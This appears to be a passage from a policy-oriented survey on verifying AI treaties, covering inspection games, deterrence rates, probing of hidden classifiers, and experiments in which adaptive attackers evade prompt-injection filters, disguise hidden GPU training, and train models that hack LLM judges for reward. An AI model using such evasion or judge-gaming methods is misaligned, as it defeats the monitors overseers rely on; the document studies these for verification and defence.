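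In their simulations on artificial data, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each party had seen only a few results. It leveled off at about 30 points, even though the parties' guesses about the rule were by then almost right. In their simulations on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, 70% of which were used to train the classifier, it was about 9 points when applicants had seen few results and still about 4 when each had seen 4,096. One simulated applicant would have received a loan if she had left her application unchanged. But the lender had turned down all but one of her neighbors in the site's social network, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and lost the loan.

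These losses arise only when the designer doesn't foresee how parties will guess the hidden classifier. Ghalme and colleagues show that a designer who knew how they would guess could account for it and learn a good classifier as usual. But in practice, hiding the classifier makes the parties' behavior harder for the designer to predict.

### Parties who respond to past classifiers

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines whether secrecy is more useful for an inspector that changes often, since parties would know only its earlier versions. In the paper's model, a designer judges parties one after another and learns from mistakes. Each party responds to a weighted average of past classifiers, in which the latest has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. If γ is near 0, parties respond almost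 only to the latest of these, and if it is near 1, they weight all of them almost equally.

Shao and colleagues compare the designer's worst-case number of mistakes when parties can see the current classifier with the number when they can't. Hiding the classifier can multiply the worst-case number by either of two factors.

One factor is 1/(1 − γ), which measures the length of the parties' memory. The proof uses an abstract network, which can be restated as an inspection problem. Suppose maintenance logs are good evidence of compliance at every site except one, where only power records are reliable, and the designer doesn't know which site is the exception. The designer starts by accepting logs everywhere and soon makes a mistake at that site. If the classifier is public, the designer switches to power records there, honest operators supply them, and the mistakes end.

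If the classifier is secret, honest operators keep submitting the logs that earlier versions accepted, and fail inspection. If the old rule accepted logs for a long time, the new rule takes 7 rounds to outweigh it in the operators' average when γ is 0.9, and 69 rounds when γ is 0.99. The designer could accept both kinds of evidence in the meantime, but that would pass violators who can produce a convincing log.

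The other factor, k_in, is the largest number of starting points from which parties can arrive at the same appearance. In the standard model, a party that sees it cannot pass leaves its features alone, so a designer who wrongly fails it sees its true features and can use them to correct the classifier. A party that is guessing may change its features and still fail. If it could have started from any of twenty positions, the designer learns much less from wrongly failing it and may make about twenty times as many mistakes. A published classifier has the same problem if parties make pointless changes.

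Each factor is unavoidable in some circumstances, though Shao and colleagues don't prove that a designer must ever suffer both in full. They provide a learning method that limits the damage to roughly the product of the two. It changes the classifier only after a set number of mistakes (12 when γ is 0.9) to give the parties' beliefs time to catch up, which frequent secret updates would not do.

These results assume that a perfect classifier exists, that the designer learns the truth after every round, and that the designer's method uses no randomness. They count the mistakes the designer makes while learning. A designer who already has the right classifier and keeps using it makes no such mistakes in this model, even without publishing it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against revising an inspector in secret than against hiding a fixed one.

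### Drawing the classifier at random

In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study designers who draw a classifier at random each round. They measure regret, the number of errors beyond those of the best fixed classifier. If the designer reveals the draw before the party responds, regret need only grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times as many excess errors. This growth rate is as good as in ordinary learning, where nobody adapts.

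If the designer hides the draw, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case the excess error rate never falls. A party that knows only the odds submits the evidence most likely to pass. An honest party can then fail, or a violator can pass, because of luck in the draw.

Even a revealed draw has limited value when a perfect classifier exists. It can reduce mistakes over a short run, but Hutton and colleagues prove that over a long run random methods have the same worst-case lower limit on mistakes as methods without randomness.

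The result on hidden draws seems to contradict Ederer and colleagues, in whose model an employer can gain by hiding which pay formula it has drawn. But their worker can prepare for both formulas by dividing effort between the tasks, whereas in Hutton and colleagues' model a party must choose one set of features, which some classifiers in the pool may pass and others fail. Hiding the draw should therefore help if honest conduct passes every inspector in the pool while a violator has to tailor its deception to each one. It may do more harm than good if honest parties also have to guess which evidence to prepare.

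### Inspection games

A designer can spare honest parties that guesswork by publishing the inspector and hiding only the time of its visits. Game theorists began to study this approach in the 1960s, for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can check only some of the items on a production line, or some of the seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), the inspected party in this game can count the visits and may wait until the inspector has none left.

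The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The party gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. Let p be the chance of an inspection in the first period. A party that violates immediately gains 1 − 2p on average. A party that waits can violate safely in the second period if the inspection has already happened, and otherwise complies, so it gains p on average. The inspector does best by making these two average gains equal, which gives p = 1/3. If the inspector were equally likely to inspect in either period, the party would wait and gain 1/2 on average instead of 1/3.

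Von Stengel extends the game to parties who intend several violations. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the party would have gained, the inspector's best probability of inspecting depends only on the numbers of periods and visits remaining and the size of the penalty relative to the gain, not on how many violations the party plans or has already got away with. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know what it has missed, which is useful for AI agreements because successful violations may leave no trace.

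### Announcing the odds

An inspector can improve on this result by announcing the probability of inspection and keeping only the outcome of the random draw secret. Michael Maschler showed this in 1966, and theorists call it *inspector leadership*. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider it a natural fit for inspection problems. Von Stengel explains that an inspector can announce how often it will inspect, while a party with a legal duty to comply can't announce that it will violate.

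In the two-period game, suppose that the inspector loses 1 from a successful violation and 0.5 from a detected one, since a violation is harmful even when caught. If neither side can commit to a strategy, the party violates in the first period two-thirds of the time. If it violated less often, the inspector would prefer to save its visit for the second period, and the party could then violate safely in the first.

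Now suppose the inspector publicly commits to letting a roulette wheel decide whether it inspects in the first period, with a probability of 1/3. The party gains nothing by violating in that period, and a slightly higher probability would make waiting the better choice. It violates only if the visit has already been used, which happens one time in three. The inspector makes the same number of visits at the same odds, but its expected loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

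If the inspector hid the odds of inspection as well, a party might underestimate them and violate. A party that overestimated them would comply, but probably only until it noticed how rarely the inspector came.

The commitment has to be credible. Once a party complies, each visit looks like wasted effort, and the inspector is tempted to skip it. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection, with a public randomizing device, instead of a fixed number of visits. This would also remove the safe period after the last visit. (Later sections explain how rivals can hold a fair draw and how announced and surprise inspections have worked in practice.)

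### The deterrence condition

Von Stengel assumes that an inspector always detects a violation in a period it inspects. An AI inspector won't, so the calculation needs a detection rate as well as an inspection rate. Let:

- G be the party's gain from a violation that succeeds;
- P be its penalty for one that the inspector detects;
- q be the probability of an inspection;
- d be the probability that an inspection detects the violation.

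The inspector catches the party with probability qd. The party's expected gain is therefore (1 − qd)G − qdP, and a violation doesn't pay if this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the condition

q ≥ G / (d(G + P)).

The table gives the lowest inspection rate that deters a party when G is 1.

| Detection rate | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% |
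| 0.05 | No rate suffices | 20% |
| 0 | No rate suffices | No rate suffices |

With a good inspector and a serious penalty, occasional visits are enough to deter violations. A mediocre inspector can compensate by visiting more often. But with a penalty of 9 and a detection rate of 0.05, a party can still expect to gain 0.5 by violating the rules, even under constant inspection.

The relevant detection rate is the one for the violation the party chooses. Suppose an inspector detects 90% of violations in testing but only 5% of those in one class. A designer who relies on the test result will set the inspection rate at 11%. A party that knows about the weak class will choose a violation from it, and the inspector will catch it about once in 180 attempts. The party's expected gain is 0.94, almost as much as with no inspection. Random timing cannot fix this weakness, because a party that expects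 to pass any inspection doesn't need to know when one will come.

Repeated inspections help only if the inspector's errors are independent. If each inspection has a separate 5% chance of detecting a violation, at least one of twenty inspections will detect it 64% of the time. But if the inspector always misses a certain kind of violation, all twenty will miss it.

Choosing the inspector itself at random can help if the party has to prepare before the choice is made. Suppose two inspectors each detect 90% of most violations but only 5% of those in their own weak class. If their weak classes differ and each inspector is equally likely to be chosen, a party that prepares for one of them faces an average detection rate of 47.5%. With a penalty of 9, an inspection rate of 21% is then enough to deter violations. If both inspectors share the same weak class, the average is still 5% and choosing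 at random doesn't help. The value of a pool of inspectors therefore depends on how much their weak classes overlap, which only experiments can establish.

States may also have unusual gains and penalties. If a party that is caught only has to abandon the violation, P is zero and the inspector would have to catch every attempt. If the advantage from a secret AI program equaled the penalty, the inspector would have to catch at least half of all attempts. A designer can estimate q and perhaps d, but G and P depend on what a rival government wants and fears.

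### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have a similar concept for parties that will cheat only if they are likely to escape detection. Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, call them *covert adversaries*. Cryptographic protocols usually assume either that parties follow the rules or that they will cheat in any way they can, and protecting against the second kind takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fall between these extremes, because they would cheat if they could avoid the embarrassment of being caught.

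Their protocols guarantee that honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, the *deterrence factor*. In one protocol, a party prepares two copies of an encrypted computation, and the other side opens one at random to check it. If one copy is falsified, the chance of catching it is 1/2, so ε is 1/2. If nine of ten copies are opened, ε is 9/10. ε corresponds to qd in the deterrence condition, so with a penalty of 9 and a gain of 1, it needs to be only 1/10.

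Cankaya applies this assumption to AI verification between rival states, but an AI inspector cannot match the guarantee of Aumann and Lindell's ε, which holds for every feasible way of cheating. A detection rate measured on sample violations holds only for violations like those in the sample, and an adaptive party will look for others. Aumann and Lindell considered and rejected a definition in which honest parties would look for suspicious patterns in one another's messages, partly because a cheat who knew the tests might bypass them.

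Deterrence also requires that a detected party suffer the penalty, and Cankaya warns that the party may avoid it by blaming a malfunction. If the other side accepts that excuse, the effect is the same as if the inspector had missed the violation. Suppose an inspector detects 30% of violations and the party explains away two-thirds of those. The effective detection rate falls to 10%, and with a penalty of 9 the required inspection rate rises from 33% to 100%.

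*Calling Out Cheaters* (2012) describes a protocol in which a party that detects cheating also obtains a certificate that can convince outsiders. The certificate reveals nothing about the detecting party's private data and cannot be forged to frame an innocent party. The threat of public exposure should deter cheating more than detection alone, so a lower detection rate may be enough.

Such proof works for cheating that outsiders can check by computation, such as replacing a file after committing to its hash. It doesn't settle whether an AI inspector was right that a program broke a rule. The accused party can admit the file is genuine and still call the verdict a false alarm.

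## What repeated verdicts reveal

Hiding an inspector protects it only while the inspected parties can't work out how it decides, and every verdict gives them some evidence. The other side also learns something about the private material from the verdicts. The two leaks benefit different people, and a limit that contains one may do little about the other.

### What the verifier learns about the party's secrets

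In Agentic Witnessing, the Verifier never sees the Prover's files, but it chooses the questions. Rowstron points out that a hostile Verifier could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on, extracting an L-bit secret in L questions. The filter on answers doesn't prevent this, because "true" and "false" are permitted answers.

The cap on questions limits how much the answers can reveal. Each answer is one of four, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Forty questions allow 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ sequences of answers, or 80 bits. Even a Verifier who extracted all 80 bits about a 256-bit key would still have about 2¹⁷⁶ of its 2²⁵⁶ possible values left to try, far too many for any computer. Model weights, which run to billions of bits, are even safer.

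Smaller secrets do not have this protection. One answer can reveal whether a laboratory has trained a model above a certain size. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one site from about a thousand, and twenty can pick out one from a million. Between rival states, the most damaging secret may be this small, such as where a facility is or whether a new method worked.

The cap also applies to each session separately. Four sessions could in theory carry 320 bits, more than the key contains, and a Verifier who received only "true" and "false" would need seven sessions to exceed the key's length. The party therefore has to limit the total over all sessions and all verifiers who might share their answers. In Rowstron's design the Prover can refuse another audit, but a treaty would probably restrict that right.

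A tighter cap would obstruct honest verification. When Rowstron's Verifier had the correct papers, its audits took between 23 and 54 questions each, and 7 of the 21 took more than 40. Rowstron suggests instead that the Prover approve each question before the Auditor answers it. This would block a question about a secret key, but it would also show the Prover what the Verifier suspects.

The figure of 80 bits counts only the content of the answers. The time the Auditor takes to answer might also reveal something, such as how many files it had to read. Rowstron proposes a fixed response time, such as 20 minutes per question, but did not build it. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, whereas the slowest audit with correct papers took 85 minutes.

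### What the party learns about the inspector

Suppose an inspector passes any material that scores at or above a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and a party can submit material with any score. The party first submits material that scores 0.5. If it passes, the threshold is 0.5 or lower, and if it fails, the threshold is higher. Each further submission at the middle of the remaining interval halves that interval. After ten verdicts, the party knows the threshold to within 1/1024.

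Far fewer verdicts may be enough. If the hidden threshold is 0.7, a score of 0.5 fails, 0.75 passes, 0.625 fails and 0.6875 fails. After these four verdicts, the party knows that 0.75 is safe and exceeds the threshold by at most 0.0625. In the earlier examples of hidden thresholds, secrecy changed the verdicts because parties guessed wrong by 0.05. A few rounds of feedback would remove most of that effect for violators who had been falling short and for honest parties who had been failing by mistake.

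Most inspectors weigh many features at once, which makes the search harder. Lowd and Meek set out the theory of such searches in 2005, according to *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). As in the spam-filter game of Dalvi and colleagues, altering the opponent's preferred input has a cost. Lowd and Meek asked against which kinds of classifier an opponent can efficiently find an input that passes at close to the lowest possible cost. "Efficiently" means that the number of queries grows polynomially, not exponentially, with quantities such as the number of features.

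Finding such an input can be much easier than learning the whole classifier. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) considers classifiers for which either the passing or the failing inputs form a single region without dents or holes. A party may need exponentially many queries to map the boundary of such a region, but not to find a passing input that is almost as close as possible to the one it wants to submit.

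*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarizes a more general result by Vorobeychik and Li, who proved that if a designer can learn a classifier efficiently, an opponent can reverse engineer it efficiently. This is discouraging for secrecy, since an inspector must be learnable for someone to have trained it. But the theorem describes how the effort grows and doesn't give the number of queries needed for any particular model.

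### Measured costs of copying and evasion

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) was an early practical study of copying models through the online services that sell their answers. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a critical review, estimated that imitating a commercial service might take ten thousand queries or more, and possibly orders of magnitude more for large neural networks.

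Cryptographers have since taken up the problem, because recovering a network's weights from its answers resembles recovering a cipher's key. Their first attacks, in 2020, needed the network's raw scores. By 2025, they had a method that needed only the final answer and, in theory, only polynomially many queries. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) identifies an exception to that query bound. The method learns a neuron's weights by finding inputs at which the neuron switches on or off. Some neurons are on for almost every input, and finding inputs that switch them off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The team instead inferred the missing weights from the next layer.

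In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same team, Ito, Miura and Todo, copied trained networks from their answers alone. They recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of test inputs. The copies gave the same answers as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but this doesn't establish how well they would do on real images. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extended copying from answers alone to a small convolutional network, a type designed for images.

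Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested the easier task of getting a single image misclassified. They tried 200 images on a standard classifier, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range. They succeeded for 55% of the images within 50 queries and for all of them within 3,000.

| Task | Target | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
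| Locate a threshold to within 1/1024 | One hidden number | 10 |
| Get one image misclassified (Liu and colleagues) | Standard image classifier | 39 (median) |
| Copy a network (Ito and colleagues) | Four hidden layers, about 14,000 weights | About 5 billion |
| Copy a network (Ito and colleagues) | Six hidden layers, about 14,000 weights | About 100 billion |

Even at a million verdicts a day, copying the smaller network would take more than 14 years, and these networks are far smaller than a language model. The attackers also knew the network's layout and could submit any input. These methods therefore could not exactly copy an inspector that issues a few verdicts a year.

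But a dishonest party doesn't need a copy if it can find one version of its material that passes. The median of 39 probably understates how hard this is in an inspection. Liu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, and their classifier had a thousand labels to choose from, whereas a violator needs one particular wrong verdict. Altering a program may also stop it from doing what the violator wants, while a slightly altered photograph still shows the same thing. Still, the gap between dozens of answers and billions is so wide that passing will very likely remain far easier than copying.

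An inspector may not notice careful probing. Blacklight, a defense that looks for series of related queries, detected none of the attacks by Liu and colleagues. *Adversarial Learning* argued that random probes, by contrast, would stand out as abnormal even if an attacker spread them over many accounts that each sent only ten.

### Rehearsal on a private copy

All these counts assume that a party must question the official inspector. A budget of forty official questions doesn't restrict a party that rehearses on its own copy of an open inspector. These private rehearsals also leave no trace in the signed record, so a party's first official inspection could follow thousands of them.

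Keeping the weights secret only partly prevents this. Rowstron's prototype relies on a commercial model, so the Prover could still use the public code and its own account to rehearse complete audits of its files, with a stand-in Verifier asking the questions. At an hour per audit, 3,000 rehearsals would take 125 days run one at a time, or 30 hours run a hundred at a time. The Prover would still have to guess what the real Verifier would ask.

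A party with no access to the model can build a substitute for it. *Security Theater* (2018) describes attackers who use a limited number of probes to train a substitute classifier, which they can then query as often as they like. The substitute's usefulness depends on how often inputs that fool it also fool the real inspector, a tendency known as *transfer*.

Limits on verdicts can therefore protect only what the party can't reproduce, such as a secret threshold, an unannounced list of questions or undisclosed weights. Banning private copies of the inspector would also hurt honest parties, who can use them to find and fix problems before an official inspection.

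### Budgets, delays and noise

If part of the inspector is secret, the simplest way to protect it is to limit how many verdicts each party receives. A party that receives three yes-or-no verdicts can locate a hidden threshold only to within 1/8 of its possible range. But a limit also hinders honest parties, which learn from verdicts in the same way. Suppose a laboratory fails because one of its sixteen procedures is faulty, and the verdict doesn't identify which. By revising half of the procedures that could be faulty before each new inspection, the laboratory can find the fault in four more verdicts. If it's allowed only two, four procedures could still be faulty, and it may have to overhaul them all.

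Delaying the verdicts is more effective. A party that must make all ten submissions before it sees any result can't use one verdict to choose the next submission. The best it can do is space the scores evenly, which locates the threshold to within 1/11 of the range instead of 1/1024. But an honest laboratory that has misunderstood a rule will repeat its mistake in all ten submissions, and any harm will continue until the verdicts arrive.

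The inspector could also give a single verdict for ten sites together. A cheating party then can't tell from a "violation" verdict which site failed. However, a "no violation" verdict confirms that every site passed, which is what a cheating party most wants to know. An honest owner with one faulty site has to investigate all ten, and the verdict also counts against the nine that complied.

Random noise makes each verdict less informative. Suppose the inspector reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. A party can run each test five times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Fifty noisy verdicts then provide about as much information as ten noise-free ones. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik and Li found that how well reverse engineering works against a randomized classifier depends on how the defender randomizes, so a more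 sophisticated scheme might be harder to reverse engineer.

But any reversed verdict is a serious error. If 10% of verdicts are reversed, one honest party in ten receives a false alarm and can't tell whether it did anything wrong, and one in ten violators whom the inspector would have caught goes free. A violator who is caught can also blame the noise. The noise seems to do more harm than good in a treaty that a single verdict could end.

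### The reusable holdout

Statisticians face a similar leak when they test many ideas on the same data. They usually reserve part of the data, called a *holdout*, to check whether a pattern found in the rest is real. If they use the results of earlier checks to choose each new idea, they gradually fit their ideas to chance patterns in the holdout, and it stops being an independent test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They assigned labels to the data at random, so there was no pattern to find and no classifier could truly be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst selected 500 of 10,000 variables, using the holdout to check each one, and built a classifier from them. On the same holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate.

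Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, keeps the analyst from querying the holdout directly. When the analyst proposes a measurement, Thresholdout compares its average on the open data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the figure for the open data, which the analyst could already calculate. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized tolerance, it returns the holdout figure with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the same experiment, with a tolerance of four percentage points, it prevented the false result. In a second data set that contained real patterns, the analyst could still find them.

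The method can answer many questions because an expected answer reveals little. A simpler version, *SparseValidate*, accepts any yes-or-no check and limits both the total number of checks and the number that may fail. If it allows 100 checks and stops after three failures, only 166,751 sequences of results are possible, so an analyst can learn at most about 17 bits, compared with 100 bits without the failure limit.

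An inspectorate could adapt this by publishing one set of tests and keeping a second set secret. Parties would prepare with the published tests, and the secret tests would mostly confirm the results. An honest party would rarely use any of its budget, while a party that had tailored its material to quirks of the published tests would soon exhaust its budget.

The honest party loses most when it fails, because it learns from SparseValidate only that something is wrong, not what, and a few such failures end the feedback. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate data set just for supplying corrections. An inspectorate could similarly run an advisory inspector that gives full explanations, provided it shares no secret tests with the inspector that issues verdicts. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a related method that also gives only yes-or-no answers, which scientists could use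 to confirm a finding before publishing it.

These guarantees cover sampling error and assume that the secret data are a random sample from the population the analyst wants to learn about. If the published and secret tests both miss the same kind of violation, a violator can commit it and pass both tests while using none of the query budget.

### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have the same problem. Contestants submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows how well they match a set of hidden answers. By submitting repeatedly, contestants can fit their entries to those answers without getting better at prediction. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, tried to prevent this mainly by limiting how often contestants could submit and, to some extent, by rounding the scores.

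Blum and Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) that this was weak protection. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the error in the displayed score can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Their alternative shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Its error grows at most in proportion to ∛(log(k)/n). For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 hidden answers, the two formulas give 0.5 and 0.12, ignoring constants.

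When Blum and Hardt simulated an attack using random guesses, the standard leaderboard soon showed scores far better than chance, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from luck. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, so using it would have done ordinary contestants little harm.

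An honest laboratory might lose more, because it needs to know whether each correction helped. If the margin is 0.05 and each correction raises its score by 0.01, the laboratory will see no change until several corrections have added up, and it may abandon useful ones in the meantime. The Ladder also displays only the best score so far, so a later decline would not show. This makes it unsuitable for checking continued compliance, but it could work for a laboratory that might submit several versions of a new model for approval before release.

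The Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A company with several subsidiaries, or a group of allied states that compare results, could gain the same advantage over an inspector that gave each subsidiary or state a separate budget.

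## Laboratory tests of fixed models against adaptive opponents

A party that has its own copy of an inspector can search it for blind spots without using up any official verdicts. Only experiments can show how often such a search succeeds. The closest experiments so far have tested filters that screen text for attacks on AI systems, a classifier that looks for hidden AI training, and language models that grade other models' work.

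### Static and adaptive tests

A *static test* runs a new defense against a fixed set of old attacks. In an *adaptive test*, the opponent knows how the defense works and designs attacks for it. A static test measures the defense's average result over the set, so a high score can hide a class of violations that the defense catches poorly and that an adaptive party would choose.

The bias grows when designers know the old attacks while building a defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many defenses for language models are built this way, and that those reporting almost no successful attacks on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new ones. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, lists eight assumptions that the work it covers never validates. The one it ranks as most consequential is that results on a fixed set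 of attacks represent safety.

An adaptive test gives no guarantee either, because a more skilled opponent may succeed where the testers failed. It can also overstate how well a defense works. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text the evaluators let it read during scoring. A stronger attack would not have exposed this problem. Testers should therefore give an inspector exactly the material it would receive in a real inspection.

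### From altered images to language models

Researchers first learned these lessons from image classifiers. After Biggio, Szegedy and others described adversarial examples in 2013 and 2014, designers proposed many defenses, but variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. A year later, with Athalye, they showed that a family of defenses had looked robust only because of faulty evaluations. According to Nasr and colleagues, the training that did produce meaningful robustness kept generating new attacks against the model, and it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

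Nasr and colleagues think that researchers working on language models then forgot much of this. They tested 12 recent defenses against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful content. Their attackers included automated searches, models trained by trial and error, and more than 500 people in an online contest. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses. The adaptive attackers raised the rate above 90% for most of the defenses. For one defense, MetaSecAlign, it rose from 2% to 96%.

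Four of the 12 resemble an answer-only inspector, since each is a separate model that reads text and labels it safe or unsafe. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The search had an advantage because it used each filter's confidence score, which an answer-only inspector would withhold. Making the filters strict enough to block the successful texts would have caused many more false alarms, because many of those texts looked harmless.

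Another defense, MELON, relies partly on an instruction that the attacker isn't supposed to know, and tests of it provide a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Hiding the design therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is a real benefit but far too small to rely on.

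Newer tests show a similar gap, though the defenses do not always fail so completely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defenses that stopped most static attacks on a small open model let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used only 40 that were already known to be vulnerable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that safety training had made two recent commercial models largely resistant to well-known static attacks, but that adaptive attacks remained far more effective.

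A defense can be useful even if it often fails. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), attackers had three rounds to refine their methods against a guard for AI agents. The guard still reduced their success rate from 55% to 27% for one family of attacks, from 53% to 43% for another, and from 45% to 27% for a third. However, a state preparing to deceive a treaty partner could run thousands of rounds.

If a party evades an inspector more than 90% of the time, the detection rate is below 10%. Under the deterrence condition, even constant inspection would then fail to deter a party whose penalty is nine times its gain from cheating. Attacks on the most resistant filter succeeded 71% of the time. An inspector evaded at that rate would detect 29% of violations, and inspecting about a third of the time would be enough to deter cheating at the same penalty.

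### Detecting hidden AI training

An inspector may do better if it relies on physical evidence. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect whether a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, is training a model, and described it in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. A treaty might restrict training but allow *inference*, the ordinary use of a finished model, so verifiers would need to tell the two apart.

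The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, taken once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. None of them reveals the model or its data. Software turns each short period of readings, usually 30 seconds, into 166 statistics, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classifies the activity as training or not.

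Rahman and Tajdari collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included ordinary training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and 421 runs of disguised training. Across all runs, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time.

They then played both evader and defender over five rounds. In each round, the evader disguised training in new ways that targeted the existing classifier's weaknesses. The defender then retrained the classifier on the new examples and added new statistics where necessary. The ranges in the table cover the different strategies within each round.

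| Round | Evader's approach | Detection before retraining | Detection after retraining on other strategies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods or using several chips | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

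The classifier detected a strategy 100% of the time once the defender had trained on examples of it. The last column is more informative, because a real evader would probably use a strategy the defender had never seen.

An evader who knew the classifier's internals escaped detection up to 94% of the time before retraining. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But every party starts with that knowledge if rivals will accept an inspector only after examining its weights.

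### The held-out-family test

The five rounds produced 20 families of evasion strategies. To estimate how the classifier would handle a new family, Rahman and Tajdari removed each family in turn from the training data and tested the classifier on the removed family. Average detection was 95.2% for the 18 families that didn't use the classifier's internals, and 92.2% for all 20.

For an adaptive party, the worst cases matter more than these averages. Detection fell to 59.1% for one of the 18 families and to 42.6% for one of the two that exploited the internals. Even 42.6% is well above the 10% that deters a party under constant monitoring with the same penalty, whereas most of the text filters fell below 10%.

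Physics probably explains much of the difference. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. An evader can spread that work out or do less of it, but can't eliminate it without giving up training. Spreading the work over several chips creates distinctive traffic between them, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of each multi-chip family when that family was held out of the classifier's training data. This is encouraging, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips.

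Some disguises also showed up in other measurements, so a party that adapts to one sensor may still be detected by another. Rahman and Tajdari measured one desktop computer's power use both at the wall socket and on the GPU. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading was 68 to 80 watts higher than the GPU reading. With several of the evasion strategies, the gap was 180 to 230 watts, because they made the rest of the computer work harder.

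Results are likely to be worse in practice, for several reasons. The same two researchers invented all the strategies, so a held-out family of strategies probably resembles the others more than a rival state's would. They tested at most eight chips at a time and didn't let the evader write custom low-level code. They also assumed that nobody could falsify the readings, which would require special hardware.

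The defender in the experiment also saw every evasion that worked. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, but much of that advantage comes from retraining on those evasions, and a regulator might never see the best ones.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of activity that wasn't training. If it judged a chip every 30 seconds and its errors were spread evenly, a chip doing only lawful work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A regulator would therefore have to wait for a pattern of alarms before acting, and an evader could try to stay just below the pattern that triggered a response.

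### Language models as judges

Many answer-only inspectors would have to read documents or code instead of power readings. The best evidence about how well such inspectors perform against adaptive opponents comes from studies of language models as judges. AI developers often use one model to grade another's answers during training, and the model being trained learns to produce whatever earns a high grade.

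*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that LLM judges accepted a lone punctuation mark or an empty opening phrase as a correct answer, with false acceptance rates of up to 80%. A designer can fix a flaw this crude after finding it, but answers that look like honest work are harder to deal with.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a fixed judge marked their answers correct. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer. The table shows the larger model's results over 150 rounds of training, on problems it had not trained on.

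| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 7 billion parameters | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen judge, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Llama judge, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen judge, 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| The correct answers (no judge) | – | 61% → 65% |

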